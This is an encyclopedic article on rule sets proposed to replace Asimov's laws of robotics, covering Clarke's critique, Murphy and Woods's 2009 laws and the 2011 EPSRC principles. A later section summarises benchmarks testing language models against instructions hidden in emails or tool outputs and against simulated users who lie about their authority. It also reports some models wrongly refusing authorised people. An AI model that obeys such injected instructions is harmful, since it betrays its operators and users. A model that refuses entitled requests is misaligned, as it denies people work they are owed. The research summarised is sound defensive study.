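# Rule sets proposed to replace Asimov's laws of robotics

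## Asimov's three laws and why people wrote substitutes

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his stories. In the stories, engineers build the laws so deeply into the robots' brains that a robot cannot simply decide to break them. Asimov wanted the laws to generate plots, but people who deal with real machines have kept returning to them. In 2007, South Korea was reportedly considering them as the basis for a Robot Ethics Charter (Simon Chesterman, *From Ethics to Law*, 2023). Since 2009, roboticists, research councils, technology executives, legislators, legal scholars and AI researchers have published short lists of rules to correct or replace Asimov's.

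Asimov first set out all three laws together in "Runaround", a story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. He gave the credit to the editor John W. Campbell, who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, put the laws into words in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier stories. They run as follows:

- First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
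- Second Law: the robot "must obey orders given it by human beings", unless obeying them would break the First Law.
- Third Law: the robot "must protect its own existence", unless doing so would break either of the other two.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a Zeroth Law, under which a robot "may not harm humanity, or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". It takes precedence over the other three laws.

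### How the laws handle an order

Sets of rules for robots differ in whom they bind, whose orders a machine must follow, who may refuse an order and on what ground, and who is responsible for harm. A rule's addressee is the party it binds, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Refusal includes a machine declining an order and a person declining to build, deploy or use a machine in some way.

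Asimov's laws address only the robot. It must obey any human being unless carrying out the order would let a human come to harm, and the robot judges whether it would. The laws do not cover who pays or takes the blame when someone is harmed.

Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, observed in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (published in two parts in *Computer*, December 1993 and January 1994) that the laws require a robot to obey "any human being" and give no one, including its owner, a special claim to obedience. If an owner orders a robot to ignore strangers, a stranger can countermand the order. Clarke saw a democratic principle in this, but also a sharp break with the usual assumption that a computer serves its owner. The laws also don't settle what happens when two people give contradictory orders of equal force. In Asimov's later novels, a robot in that position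 can freeze.

One of Asimov's characters wonders whether a robot must follow the orders of a child, an idiot or a criminal. As worded, the Second Law requires it to obey even foolish or illegal orders, unless obeying would hurt someone. Clarke thought a robot might need to recognise such orders and decline or at least query them, but that would be an addition to the laws.

How much the robot can refuse depends heavily on how it understands "harm". If hurt feelings count, it can refuse a very wide range of orders. Asimov wrote about a mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. Refusal also depends on what the robot knows. In another story, somebody orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it, and the drinker dies of poison. Neither robot had a reason to refuse. A character in that story complains that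 the First Law really covers only harm a robot knows about.

Clarke found another gap in the stories where a human tells a robot to do nothing until called. Asimov seems never to have worked out whether the laws still operate in a waiting robot. If they do not, a burglar can disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

The Zeroth Law greatly expands a robot's grounds for refusing an order, and the person giving the order cannot check the new ones. A robot can see whether an order would injure one person, but judging harm to humanity means forecasting the effects on billions of people, and one of Asimov's own robots objects that the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". In the novel, the robots formulate the law themselves, having judged that they can apply it better than anyone else. Clarke concluded that robots under the 1985 laws would tend towards paternalism, and in the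 later novels a telepathic robot does manipulate people for their own good.

### Three complaints

Roboticists mostly objected that no machine could apply the laws. In the mid-2000s a researcher at the University of Memphis emailed several of them to ask whether the laws were feasible, and posted the answers as *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College replied that most robots could not even recognize a person, which was the easiest concept the laws required. Robots would also have to understand "harm", "intentions" and "self", and work out in advance whether an action would break a rule. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how a programmer would encode "come to harm". His colleague David Bourne pointed out that checking for danger is itself an action with possible consequences, so a robot that checked every action would never finish. Maja Matarić of the University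 of Southern California wrote that robotics textbooks leave the laws out because real safety software is complex and distributed and does not break down into a ranking of rules. In 2009 two American researchers made similar objections to each law before proposing their own, and in 2017 the European Parliament stated that the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

Part of this is now out of date. Software routinely picks out people in camera images, and a language model can discuss the meaning of "harm" at length without a programmer having defined it. Aaron Sloman, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, made a point in the same exchange that still holds. A parent who forcibly restrains a child about to do something dangerous is being a good parent, while a stranger who did the same might be doing harm. Preventing harm to one person can also cause harm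 to another, and Asimov's wording gives no way to weigh one against the other. Better perception does not help with either problem. Chesterman goes further, arguing that people who hope to reduce ethics to a few dozen words misunderstand what ethics and law are.

Clarke drew the most sweeping conclusion, that the stories together disprove the idea Asimov began with and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction is weak support for so broad a claim, because Asimov needed the laws to fail, or at least cause trouble, to have a plot. The stories are good evidence that the laws' wording has gaps, but much weaker evidence of how often those gaps would make a real robot misbehave.

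Another criticism, which Chesterman credits to the law professor Jack Balkin, is that the laws put obligations on the technology and leave out the people who create it. Chesterman adds that they are not law in the sense of a command that a state enforces, since they limit what the fictional robots can do and do not tell anybody what they ought to do. The omission of the creators matters most after an accident. In most of Asimov's robot stories the manufacturer owns the robots even while customers use them, so it is fairly easy to say who is liable. Outside fiction, Clarke found large uncertainties, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays, and he wanted legislators to assign responsibility in advance so that everyone involved would take care. Sloman held that robot designers have the same duties as the designer of a nuclear power plant or a giant dam, at least while robots are unlike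 people.

This complaint reflects a choice between two projects. In the first, human designers follow ethical principles and build limits into the machine. In the second, the machine itself has the principles and reasons from them. Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, counts only the second as machine ethics. The British roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) describes machine ethics as basic research by a small group of scholars, whereas robot ethics has a large community already moving towards standards and policy. Asimov's laws belong to the second project, but anyone who wants rules that a court or regulator can use today will probably want the first.

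The last complaint is that the laws would be unjust to a robot that was a person. Sloman wrote in 2006 that they "just express a form of racialism or speciesism." He saw no reason to subject a robot to different ethical rules if it was as intelligent as a human being, had been around as long and had as many friends and dependents. He thought that building the laws into such a robot would in some cases be unethical, even if it was feasible.

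Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, developed this into a full argument, which she presented in 2005 and published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2008. Her test case is Andrew, the robot in Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Bullies order Andrew to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey. The First Law stops him from fighting back, since he might hurt them, and the Third Law, which tells him to protect himself, yields to the other two. He is saved only because a human friend arrives.

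Suppose first that Andrew has moral standing, meaning that his interests count when others decide how to act. Philosophers have proposed tests for this, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, the ability to want the thing one claims a right to, and the ability to act on moral principles. Anderson argues that Andrew passes most and perhaps all of them, so laws that make him obey everyone make him a slave. Anderson and Anderson (2011) add in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that, in this story, Asimov himself rejected the laws as a basis for machine ethics.

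Anderson concedes that the tests would be very hard to run on a real machine, because a sceptic can always reply that somebody programmed it to talk that way. She therefore adds an argument for robots without moral standing, based on Immanuel Kant's view of animals. Kant held that animals have no moral standing but that people should still not mistreat them, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards human beings too. Anderson thinks the same applies to robots, and that the argument gets stronger the more they resemble people. She argues that if the laws let people abuse humanlike machines, people will end up abusing each other.

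This branch of the argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on a psychological claim, that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people. The illustration is a scene Asimov invented, in which the bullies go on to insult Andrew's rescuer. The argument also doesn't fully support the complaint. Kant allowed people to use animals for their own ends, and Anderson accepts that on Kant's view people could make such robots work for them. Kant would condemn an order to mistreat the robot, but an extra ground for refusal in the Second Law would deal with that. Anderson also acknowledges, in a note to the journal version, that the laws strictly give humans no permissions or obligations. She reads them as a licence for mistreatment because no other principle covers how people should treat robots.

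Joanna Bryson rejected the comparison with persons in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that robots are artifacts of human culture and intelligence, so the ethics that applies to them differs fundamentally from the ethics that applies to other intelligent beings. She and Sloman could both be right, since he is discussing what people would owe a robot with a life like a human's and she is asking whether anyone should build one. Either way, the complaint applies only to robots of that kind, and it does not justify rewriting the Second Law for a warehouse robot.

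### Repair or replacement

A critic who accepts some of these complaints can patch the laws or start again with different ones. Clarke tried patching first. He asked what further laws the robots in the stories must already be following, given how they behave, and wrote them down. The full set, whose wording Nick Porcino, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, reproduces from a report for the US Office of Naval Research, has seven parts:

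- The Meta-Law: no robot may do anything "unless its actions are subject to the Laws of Robotics".
- Law Zero: Asimov's Zeroth Law.
- Law One: Asimov's First Law, "unless this would violate a higher-order Law".
- Law Two: orders from human beings bind a robot, and so do orders from "superordinate robots", unless an order would break one of the laws above.
- Law Three: each robot has to keep any superordinate robot in existence, and itself too, as long as no higher-order law stands in the way.
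- Law Four: a robot "must perform the duties for which it has been programmed", again subject to the laws above.
- The Procreation Law: a robot may take no part in designing or making another robot "unless the new robot's actions are subject to the Laws of Robotics".

Each addition fills a gap in Asimov's laws. The original three cover dealings between robots and people but offer little help when there are many robots and some are in charge of others. Without the new clause in Law Two, a human would have to order every junior robot to obey its robot overseer, and somebody would then have to work out how far that order reached. Law Three protects the overseer because the other robots depend on it. Law Four spares owners the tedium of repeatedly telling a robot to do its job. The Procreation Law is meant for future factories in which robots build robots.

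The repair barely changes the answers to the four questions. All seven laws are still addressed to robots, none covers liability, and any human may still command any robot. Law Four makes the consequence of this plainer, because it ranks a robot's programmed duties below orders, so a passer-by can call a robot away from the work its owner bought it to do. The only new source of commands is the superordinate robot, and it is unclear how its orders rank against a human's. Clarke explains that a robot overseer's order ranks lower, but Law Two as Porcino reproduces it lists one after the other without ranking them.

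Clarke thought the expanded set of laws was poor engineering. The extra laws were easy to write, he said, but needing them was a warning, because each one added complexity and new ways to go wrong. He then suggested using Asimov's ideas as guidelines for the people who conceive, design, test, use and maintain robotic systems. This meant asking professional bodies to re-examine their codes of ethics and legislators to settle liability. That comes close to replacing the laws, because the rules now apply to people instead of the machine. But he expected that rules for real robots would have to come from a political process, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" and not a specification that anyone could program.

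## Murphy and Woods's laws of responsible robotics (2009)

Two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, published three laws of "responsible robotics" in the July/August 2009 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Murphy, of Texas A&M University, is an expert in rescue robots and in how people and robots work together. Woods runs a laboratory at Ohio State University and studies the safety of automation.

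Murphy described the article's origins in *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the blog of CRASAR, her rescue-robotics centre. Fieldwork had convinced her that the worst problem with rescue robots was how badly they suited their users, even though their movement, radios and sensors were also poor. She thought researchers who talked about satisfying Asimov's laws were missing this. One told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat, which include people. Then Woods told her to drop everything and read *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book about teaching robots right from wrong, and she drafted her alternative on a Saturday morning. To make a point, she insisted on exactly three laws that mirrored Asimov's, although she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over. The parallel with Asimov is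 therefore partly rhetorical and in places strained.

### Who makes the moral decision

Murphy and Woods took the distinction between functional and operational morality from the book that had annoyed them. Functional morality assumes that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions itself. Operational morality attributes what a robot does, or fails to do, to the decisions of the people who invent, make, commission, deploy and handle it.

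Murphy and Woods think Asimov's laws deal only with functional morality. If a delivery robot knocks over a patient in a hospital corridor, the functional question is what the robot decided. The operational questions are who chose its sensors, who set its speed, who sent it down that corridor and who should have been watching. Murphy and Woods expect the operational questions to remain however autonomous robots become.

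Murphy and Woods's main objection to the First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, so the owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it, while companies often blame human error even when the system was running by itself. People also make decisions knowing that they may have to explain them to others, and that a poor explanation will have consequences. Murphy and Woods argue that a robot would have to be accountable in the same way before it could count as a moral agent. They add that the First Law is an anachronism because armies already arm robots, and they share the other roboticists' doubts about whether a machine can recognise people.

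Much of their case against the Second Law is out of date, because it relied on the limits of computers in 2009, which understood speech only in narrow, well-structured tasks and could not hold open-ended conversations. But they also thought the law came close to a better idea, that robots should take notice of people. Two of their examples don't involve obedience. They asked whether a hospital robot that merely avoids hitting anyone is good enough, or whether it should acknowledge people with an "excuse me", and whether a passer-by would realise that a robot in a public place could pass on a report of a fire.

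Murphy and Woods complained that real robots do too little to protect themselves, as the Third Law requires. A cheap Roomba vacuum detects stairs, while many expensive commercial robots cannot fully protect themselves. Designers of bomb-disposal robots leave the robot's safety to a remote operator, who works through a poor interface with a time delay and may be tired or overloaded. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Guarded motion, a remedy known since the 1960s, lets a person drive while onboard software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. Murphy and Woods suspected that manufacturers left it out because it needs extra sensors, and customers who expect no trouble see little reason to pay for them.

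### The three replacements

Murphy and Woods numbered their laws as Asimov did. By subject, they are a deployment law, a role law and a transfer law:

- Deployment: a human may not deploy a robot unless the whole "human-robot work system" meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
- Role: "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles."
- Transfer: a robot must have "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", meaning enough freedom to act by itself in the situation it is in, as long as control can pass smoothly to other agents and the other two laws still hold.

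In practice, all three laws apply to the people who design and deploy robots, although only the deployment law is addressed to a human. The other two have a robot as their grammatical subject, but Murphy and Woods explain the role law as a requirement for how people build robots, and a robot cannot give itself the autonomy that the third law requires.

The deployment law covers the robot together with the people and procedures around it. Murphy and Woods had their own colleagues in mind, writing that some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission. In 1995, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the required permits, and the authorities stopped the team in Kansas.

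Murphy and Woods considered obeying the law only the minimum. They wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, return home when they lose the radio signal and stop when they lose GPS. They also wanted every project to have a written safety plan and checklists. As a test, a developer can imagine what a group of experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, would write about the robot after an accident. The charter that the European Parliament attached to its 2017 resolution on robotics has similar wording.

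The deployment law omits two parts of Asimov's First Law. It does not forbid a robot to injure people, so it permits an armed robot that meets the legal and professional standards. It also has no clause about inaction, so a robot has no duty to rescue anyone. Unlike Asimov's laws, however, it gives an engineer grounds to refuse to put a robot into service when the arrangements around it are unsafe.

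Murphy and Woods's laws do not specify who pays for harm. They assumed that ordinary product liability would apply. Gunkel's *Mind the gap* (2017) challenges this kind of assumption, arguing that autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots each open gaps in the usual way of assigning responsibility. Murphy and Woods had already answered part of this. They wrote that disturbances are practically certain even if nobody could have predicted a particular one, so a designer cannot plead surprise. That establishes a duty to prepare, but it does not settle how a manufacturer, an operator and a supplier of training data should divide the blame when a robot that they all prepared carefully still hurts somebody.

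The role law replaces obedience. Asimov's robots treat whatever a human tells them as an order from a superior. Murphy and Woods wanted the relationship between the person and the robot to decide how far the robot has to respond, and in what manner. They gave three examples of a robot not doing as it is told:

- It might ignore a hacker completely.
- If a speaker goes beyond their authority, it might say "please have your superior confirm your request".
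- If someone gets in the way of a police robot, it might warn them that "interference with a law enforcement robot may be a violation".

In each case the robot refuses because of who is giving the order, whereas under Asimov's Second Law it refuses because of what the order would do. Considering the speaker's role solves the problem Clarke described of a stranger countermanding an owner. Murphy and Woods thought it might also address worries about people abusing robots, since the bullies who order Andrew to take himself apart have no role that entitles them to give that order.

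A person's role can also entitle them to a robot's attention without giving them authority over it, as when a robot says "excuse me" to someone in a corridor. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), the press release for the article, describes the law more narrowly. Because robots will have limited ability to understand orders, designers will build them to respond to a suitable set of orders from a limited number of people.

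The role law also has a weakness when an authorized person gives a bad order, such as a supervisor telling a warehouse robot to drive through a crowded aisle. The supervisor has the right role, and the law's wording contains no exception for harm. One can argue that obeying would not be an "appropriate" response, but then that one word has to provide all the protection that Asimov's First Law did. Otherwise protection has to come earlier, from people not deploying a robot that would accept such an order.

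The transfer law covers moments when a task has to pass between robot and person. In the press release, Woods gives the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to, in which case control has to pass smoothly to the right human. Murphy and Woods wrote that "bumpy" transfers of control are a known cause of failure when people work with automation, and that developers neglect them when they concentrate on making the robot independent. Designers therefore have to identify in advance which kinds of situation require a transfer and make the exchange part of each person's role.

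A person in a given role may therefore not always have full control. Murphy and Woods accepted this openly, giving the example of aircraft software that stops a pilot from overriding certain commands when there is too little time to react. They also said that designers should work out when the robot is better informed than the human, for instance because of a radio delay. A machine can therefore refuse a command even from a fully authorised person if it is better placed to act at that moment. Under guarded motion, by contrast, the robot always obeys an explicit order. The law does not specify which approach should apply to a particular machine.

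The law also does not define how quick or well prepared a transfer must be to count as smooth. This matters because a robot can give up control at the right time to someone who is not ready for it, like the tired bomb-squad operator Murphy and Woods describe. The case for the law rests on decades of research into people who have been "out of the loop" while automation did the work. Murphy and Woods cited this research, which covers autopilots and cascading disturbances, and wrote that designers who disregard it breach their ethical obligation.

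### Can a machine rank orders by who gave them?

Murphy and Woods conceded that the role law would need significant research, particularly on how robots can perceive and identify the people around them, their roles and social cues. A robot has to work out who is speaking and then give that person's words the right weight. Researchers have since measured this weighing in language models.

A language model receives a system message from the operator that sets it up for a task, a user message from whoever is typing, and tool outputs, which are texts such as emails or web pages that the model fetches while working. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to rank these sources, with the system message first and tool outputs last. Under this ranking, an instruction that a criminal has hidden in an email has about the same standing as one from Murphy and Woods's hacker.

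In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. They ran each task three ways: with all the instructions in one message, with the instructions spread over several sources that agreed, and with a lower-ranked source contradicting a higher one. In one task, the system message asks for the verbs in the user's text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes answered with the verbs in Spanish.

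The best model, GPT-4o, scored 91.9 out of 100 with a single message and 70.0 when the sources conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0. Tone affected the scores, though it should not have. When the researchers made only the lower-ranked instruction stricter in the verb task, the average score fell from 31.8 to 9.3. Telling the models the order of priority hardly helped.

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, including simulated coding, shop and health-support agents that call tools themselves. On average, models followed the operator's rule in 84.6% of cases where a user contradicted it, and kept to the user's task in 69.6% of cases where a tool output contradicted it. Scores varied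 widely. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and 97.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%, while Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. A high score on one measure did not guarantee a high score on the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first but only 61.2% on the second.

Two of their results bear directly on the role law. Models were better at resisting unauthorised actions, which matter more for a robot, than at resisting changes to their answers. They refused to close other customers' support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but kept to the right language in only 45.9% of cases when a tool output contained an instruction to switch.

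The other result concerns prescribed replies, like the robot's request for a superior's confirmation. Making the operator's rule more emphatic raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the rule also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average was 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A pass at that level required both keeping the rule and giving the prescribed reply, so the drop shows that responding in the right way is harder than refusing the request, but not that models broke the rule more often.

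A model may also favour a source for reasons unrelated to rank. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting and style. Some favoured the operator, some the user, and others neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By adjusting that activity, they raised its compliance with the operator from 13.2% to 53.0%, though only for this one model and four conflicts.

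Real organisations have more than three ranks. OpenAI's rules for its models define five levels of authority, and a hospital or police force has many more. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that created IHEval, gave each instruction a numbered privilege level and used up to 12 levels in 853 tasks. In the coding tasks, for example, one instruction might ask for tabs and a higher-ranked one for two spaces.

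The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. The scoring is harsh, because a model fails a task if it misses any one of the winning instructions, and the average coding task has six. But even with that number fixed, adding levels and conflicts lowered accuracy by up to 24.1 points. For five of the six models tested, small changes to the privilege numbers changed the outcome in at least 8% of cases, even though the order of the numbers stayed the same. Such changes would not affect a model that ranked instructions purely by authority.

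*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to what Murphy and Woods described than these tests, none of which involves people with jobs. It gave 26 models simultaneous requests from several invented employees, each with a job title, a temperament and an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The tested model had to list the requests it accepted and those it refused, and it lost points for wrongly accepting or wrongly refusing a request.

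In a second test, the model had to guard confidential information, such as a salary database that an HR director may consult but an engineer may not. Some simulated users lied about their authorisation or played a role to get access. The researchers separately scored how well the model protected the information and how well it served people who were entitled to an answer.

| Model | Choosing whose requests to follow | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised people |
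|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 84.7 | 90.1 |

The strongest models chose the right requests almost every time, so for them, ranking a few colleagues by authority is close to solved when the authority is stated. The results in the other two columns are less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked anything, but it often failed people who had a right to an answer. This also breaks the role law, because a robot that turns away the HR director is not responding as appropriate for her role. Under continued pressure, Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

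In the first test, a model could only accept or refuse a request. It would have earned no credit for asking a superior for confirmation, the middle course that Murphy and Woods wanted.

In all of these tests, the model was given the speaker's identity or rank. In the office tests, it could always see each employee's role and authority. A robot in a corridor would have to infer them from a face, a voice or a badge, and Murphy's heat-avoiding robot shows how easily a machine can respond to a cue and miss what the cue is supposed to indicate. The measurements support the second half of the role law, giving known people the right weight, but add little to what Murphy and Woods said about the first half, recognizing people's roles.

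### Do these laws still need a moral robot?

According to Murphy, the article drew hate mail. It also became a standard reference. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* lists Murphy and Woods's laws directly after Asimov's. Their laws are soft law, meaning that no court enforces them.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Computer Society, 2016), published in the same magazine as Murphy and Woods's laws, objects that both their laws and Asimov's assume a robot can make moral decisions. It argues that such decisions are grounded in the way humans and machines depend on each other.

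This criticism is unfair if applied to all three laws, because the deployment law places no duty on the robot. Murphy and Woods also insisted on interdependence themselves. They treated humans and robots as "joint cognitive systems" and placed responsibility for a robot's successes and failures with the human groups that have a stake in them.

The role law is more open to criticism, but it can be read in a way that needs no moral robot. A hospital could list who may order what, and the robot would check each speaker against the list. The people who wrote the list would have made the moral decisions in advance. Software can also do the checking. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules about authority and privacy outside the language model, so the model's judgement does not decide who gets access. In the office tests described above, the system protected private information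 against every kind of attack in the benchmark and improved how well models followed instructions.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious. They tried written policies and request filters as simple baselines, got mixed results, and warned against assuming that either is enough. But they agree about where authority should come from. They want deployed systems to take it from explicit policies that others can audit, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They call their fixed ranking of employees a feature of the test, not a recommendation.

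A list only covers the cases its authors thought of, though, and Woods said in the press release that robots exist in an open world where nobody can predict everything. If a visitor shouted at a hospital robot to stop because a child had fallen behind it, a robot that went strictly by rank would carry on, because visitors have no authority over its work. A careful designer would foresee this case and let anybody stop the machine. In cases nobody foresaw, the robot has to judge for itself what response is appropriate, and there the 2016 objection holds. The transfer law has the same problem when control has to change hands in a situation the designers did not foresee.

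## The British research councils' Principles of Robotics (2011)

Murphy and Woods kept the form of Asimov's laws, but a British group that met a year later dropped it and wrote its rules explicitly for the people who design, build, sell and use robots.

In September 2010, two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), brought about 25 people to a hotel in the New Forest. Roboticists and AI researchers made up the core, and the rest came from fields such as law, psychology, philosophy and art history. The roboticist Alan Winfield reported from the retreat, in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010), that the idea had come up in an EPSRC panel on societal issues in November 2009.

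Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the funders feared the British public would reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that this would hurt the economy. They also wanted to shift media attention away from particular people who were promoting fear of robots. Nobody had asked the guests for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so the group spent much of the last day writing one.

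Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, wrote the first draft, three "Laws for Roboticists", on the back of an envelope. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), she explained that robots could not understand or reason about commands in ordinary language, whereas the people who design, buy, operate and modify them understand both law and social ethics. She credited Winfield with concluding that roboticists, not robots, needed the laws. Her point about language is out of date, but she also argued that robots are not subjects of the law, and that reason does not depend on what they can understand. A smaller group that included Winfield and Bryson then reworked the draft and added two rules.

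The EPSRC put the principles on its website in 2011, and Winfield presented them in *New Scientist* that May. In *Revisiting Asimov*, Winfield (2011) called them a first draft and a "negotiated compromise", and said he was not entirely happy with some details. The principles were not formally published until April 2017, when Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) printed them in *Connection Science* as *Principles of robotics*, with only minor corrections to the grammar.

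### The five principles and the seven messages

Each principle has a semi-legal version and a plainer one for the general public. All but the last open with a statement about what robots or humans are.

| Principle | Semi-legal version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons | Robots are "multi-use tools". Nobody should design them "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans". The only exception is "in the interests of national security". | Robots should not be weapons, "except for national security reasons". |
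| 2. Compliance | "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." People should design and operate robots to comply, "as far as is practicable", with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. | People should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy. |
| 3. Safety | Robots are products. Their designers should use "processes which assure their safety and security". | Robots should be safe and secure, like other products. |
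| 4. Transparency | Robots are "manufactured artefacts". Their design should not deceive in order "to exploit vulnerable users", and "their machine nature should be transparent". | Nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. |
| 5. Responsibility | "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." | Anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. |

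The two versions differ slightly. The plain compliance principle drops "as far as is practicable", which makes it stricter, and the reference to fundamental rights, which makes it narrower. The plain transparency principle forbids exploitation but omits the requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent. The group wrote the plain versions to be easier to say and probably did not intend these differences, but one of them matters a good deal for a later objection.

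The seven messages that go with the principles are for researchers and the public:

- Robots can do immense good, and the group wants to encourage responsible research.
- Bad practice harms everyone in the field.
- Dealing with obvious public concerns helps everyone make progress.
- Roboticists need to show that they are committed to the best standards of practice.
- They should work with experts in the social sciences, law, philosophy and the arts.
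- They should ask whether there are limits to what they ought to make openly available.
- When they see false stories in the press, they will contact the journalists.

Most of these messages are about the reputation of robotics, which fits the funders' reason for calling the meeting. The commentary warns that irresponsible colleagues could put roboticists in the same position as scientists working on genetically modified crops, whose statements to the press made no difference. The message about openness came from a discussion of open-source software, in which the group wondered what would happen when amateur hackers got hold of robots. The opening message began as a "0th" rule, which the group added midway through so that the list would not seem wholly negative.

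### What became of Asimov's laws

Boden and colleagues repeated the familiar objections that Asimov's laws are fictional and unworkable, but they rejected the laws mainly for treating robots as if they were people. They argued that any law should apply to the humans who design and use robots.

According to Bryson, the group meant its first three principles to correct Asimov's three laws, in order. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure anyone. The group thought a robot cannot be responsible for killing, so its weapons principle is instead a rule that people should not make robots into tools for killing.

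Asimov's Second Law requires robots to follow instructions. Bryson wrote that "even the notion of obeying implied moral agency", so the group removed obedience. The principle that replaced it began as a statement that robots are ordinary technology and have to meet ordinary standards and laws. As the group developed the list, it added a warning about privacy. A household robot hears conversations and learns people's routines, and a family may treat it like a pet and forget that it can pass everything on to the outside world. This is why privacy is the only right that the principle names.

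The Third Law protects the robot, but in Bryson's view robots have no selves to protect. The safety principle instead protects people from badly made robots, and gives a robot's manufacturer the same responsibility as the maker of a car or a power tool. Edwards's envelope draft still allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", a remnant of Asimov that the group deleted. Boden and colleagues explained that they did not want owners or manufacturers to arm a robot against thieves and vandals, for instance with built-in tasers. They noted that ruling this out went further than existing law, under which the only question would be whether the owner had committed an offence such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

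Besides removing the taser, the deletion left the British principles with no requirement for the kind of self-protection that Murphy and Woods wanted, such as a sensor that detects stairs, unless a fall would endanger somebody. The principles don't forbid such protection.

Bryson's account should be taken seriously because she was there and checked her reconstruction with other authors, who agreed with it. However, she wrote it more than five years afterwards, in defence of the principles. Edwards's post from the week of the retreat supports her on the main point, since it presents the three draft rules as an answer to Asimov's and puts them in the same order.

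### Orders and refusals

None of the principles requires a robot to obey or refuse anyone. The commentary describes robots as "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify", but does not specify whose goals take priority. If an owner and a visitor want different things from a robot, its design determines what it does. Murphy and Woods's role law, by contrast, required the designer to consider who was speaking.

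Principles of Robotics treats authority as a matter between people. It says the owner sometimes has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child to play with. It also considers a care robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The benefit has to be balanced against that person's privacy and right to control their own life, including by refusing treatment. The robot has no power to refuse the hospital, but the document suggests off-switches as one way for designers to respect the person's rights.

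A robot might still fail to carry out an unlawful order because its designer had made that action impossible. The drafters thought people could design robots to act in line with human laws. Suppose the hospital tells the care robot to keep recording after the patient has withdrawn consent. A designer who foresaw this could make the robot stop recording when consent is withdrawn. If nobody did, the robot would keep recording, and the hospital and perhaps the designer would be responsible.

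Under the principles, designers are responsible for most refusals. They should decline to build a weapon except for national security, a robot armed to defend itself, or a toy that exploits a lonely owner's affection. The drafters' example of exploitation is a manufacturer who claims that a robot companion has needs or desires so that the owner or the family will spend more money on it.

The phrase "as far as is practicable" weakens the compliance principle. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, pointed out that nobody can normally plead that they obeyed the law only as far as was practicable, and wanted the phrase explained or removed. The best defence of the phrase, that designers cannot build the whole of the law into a machine, does not excuse operators, whom the principle also covers.

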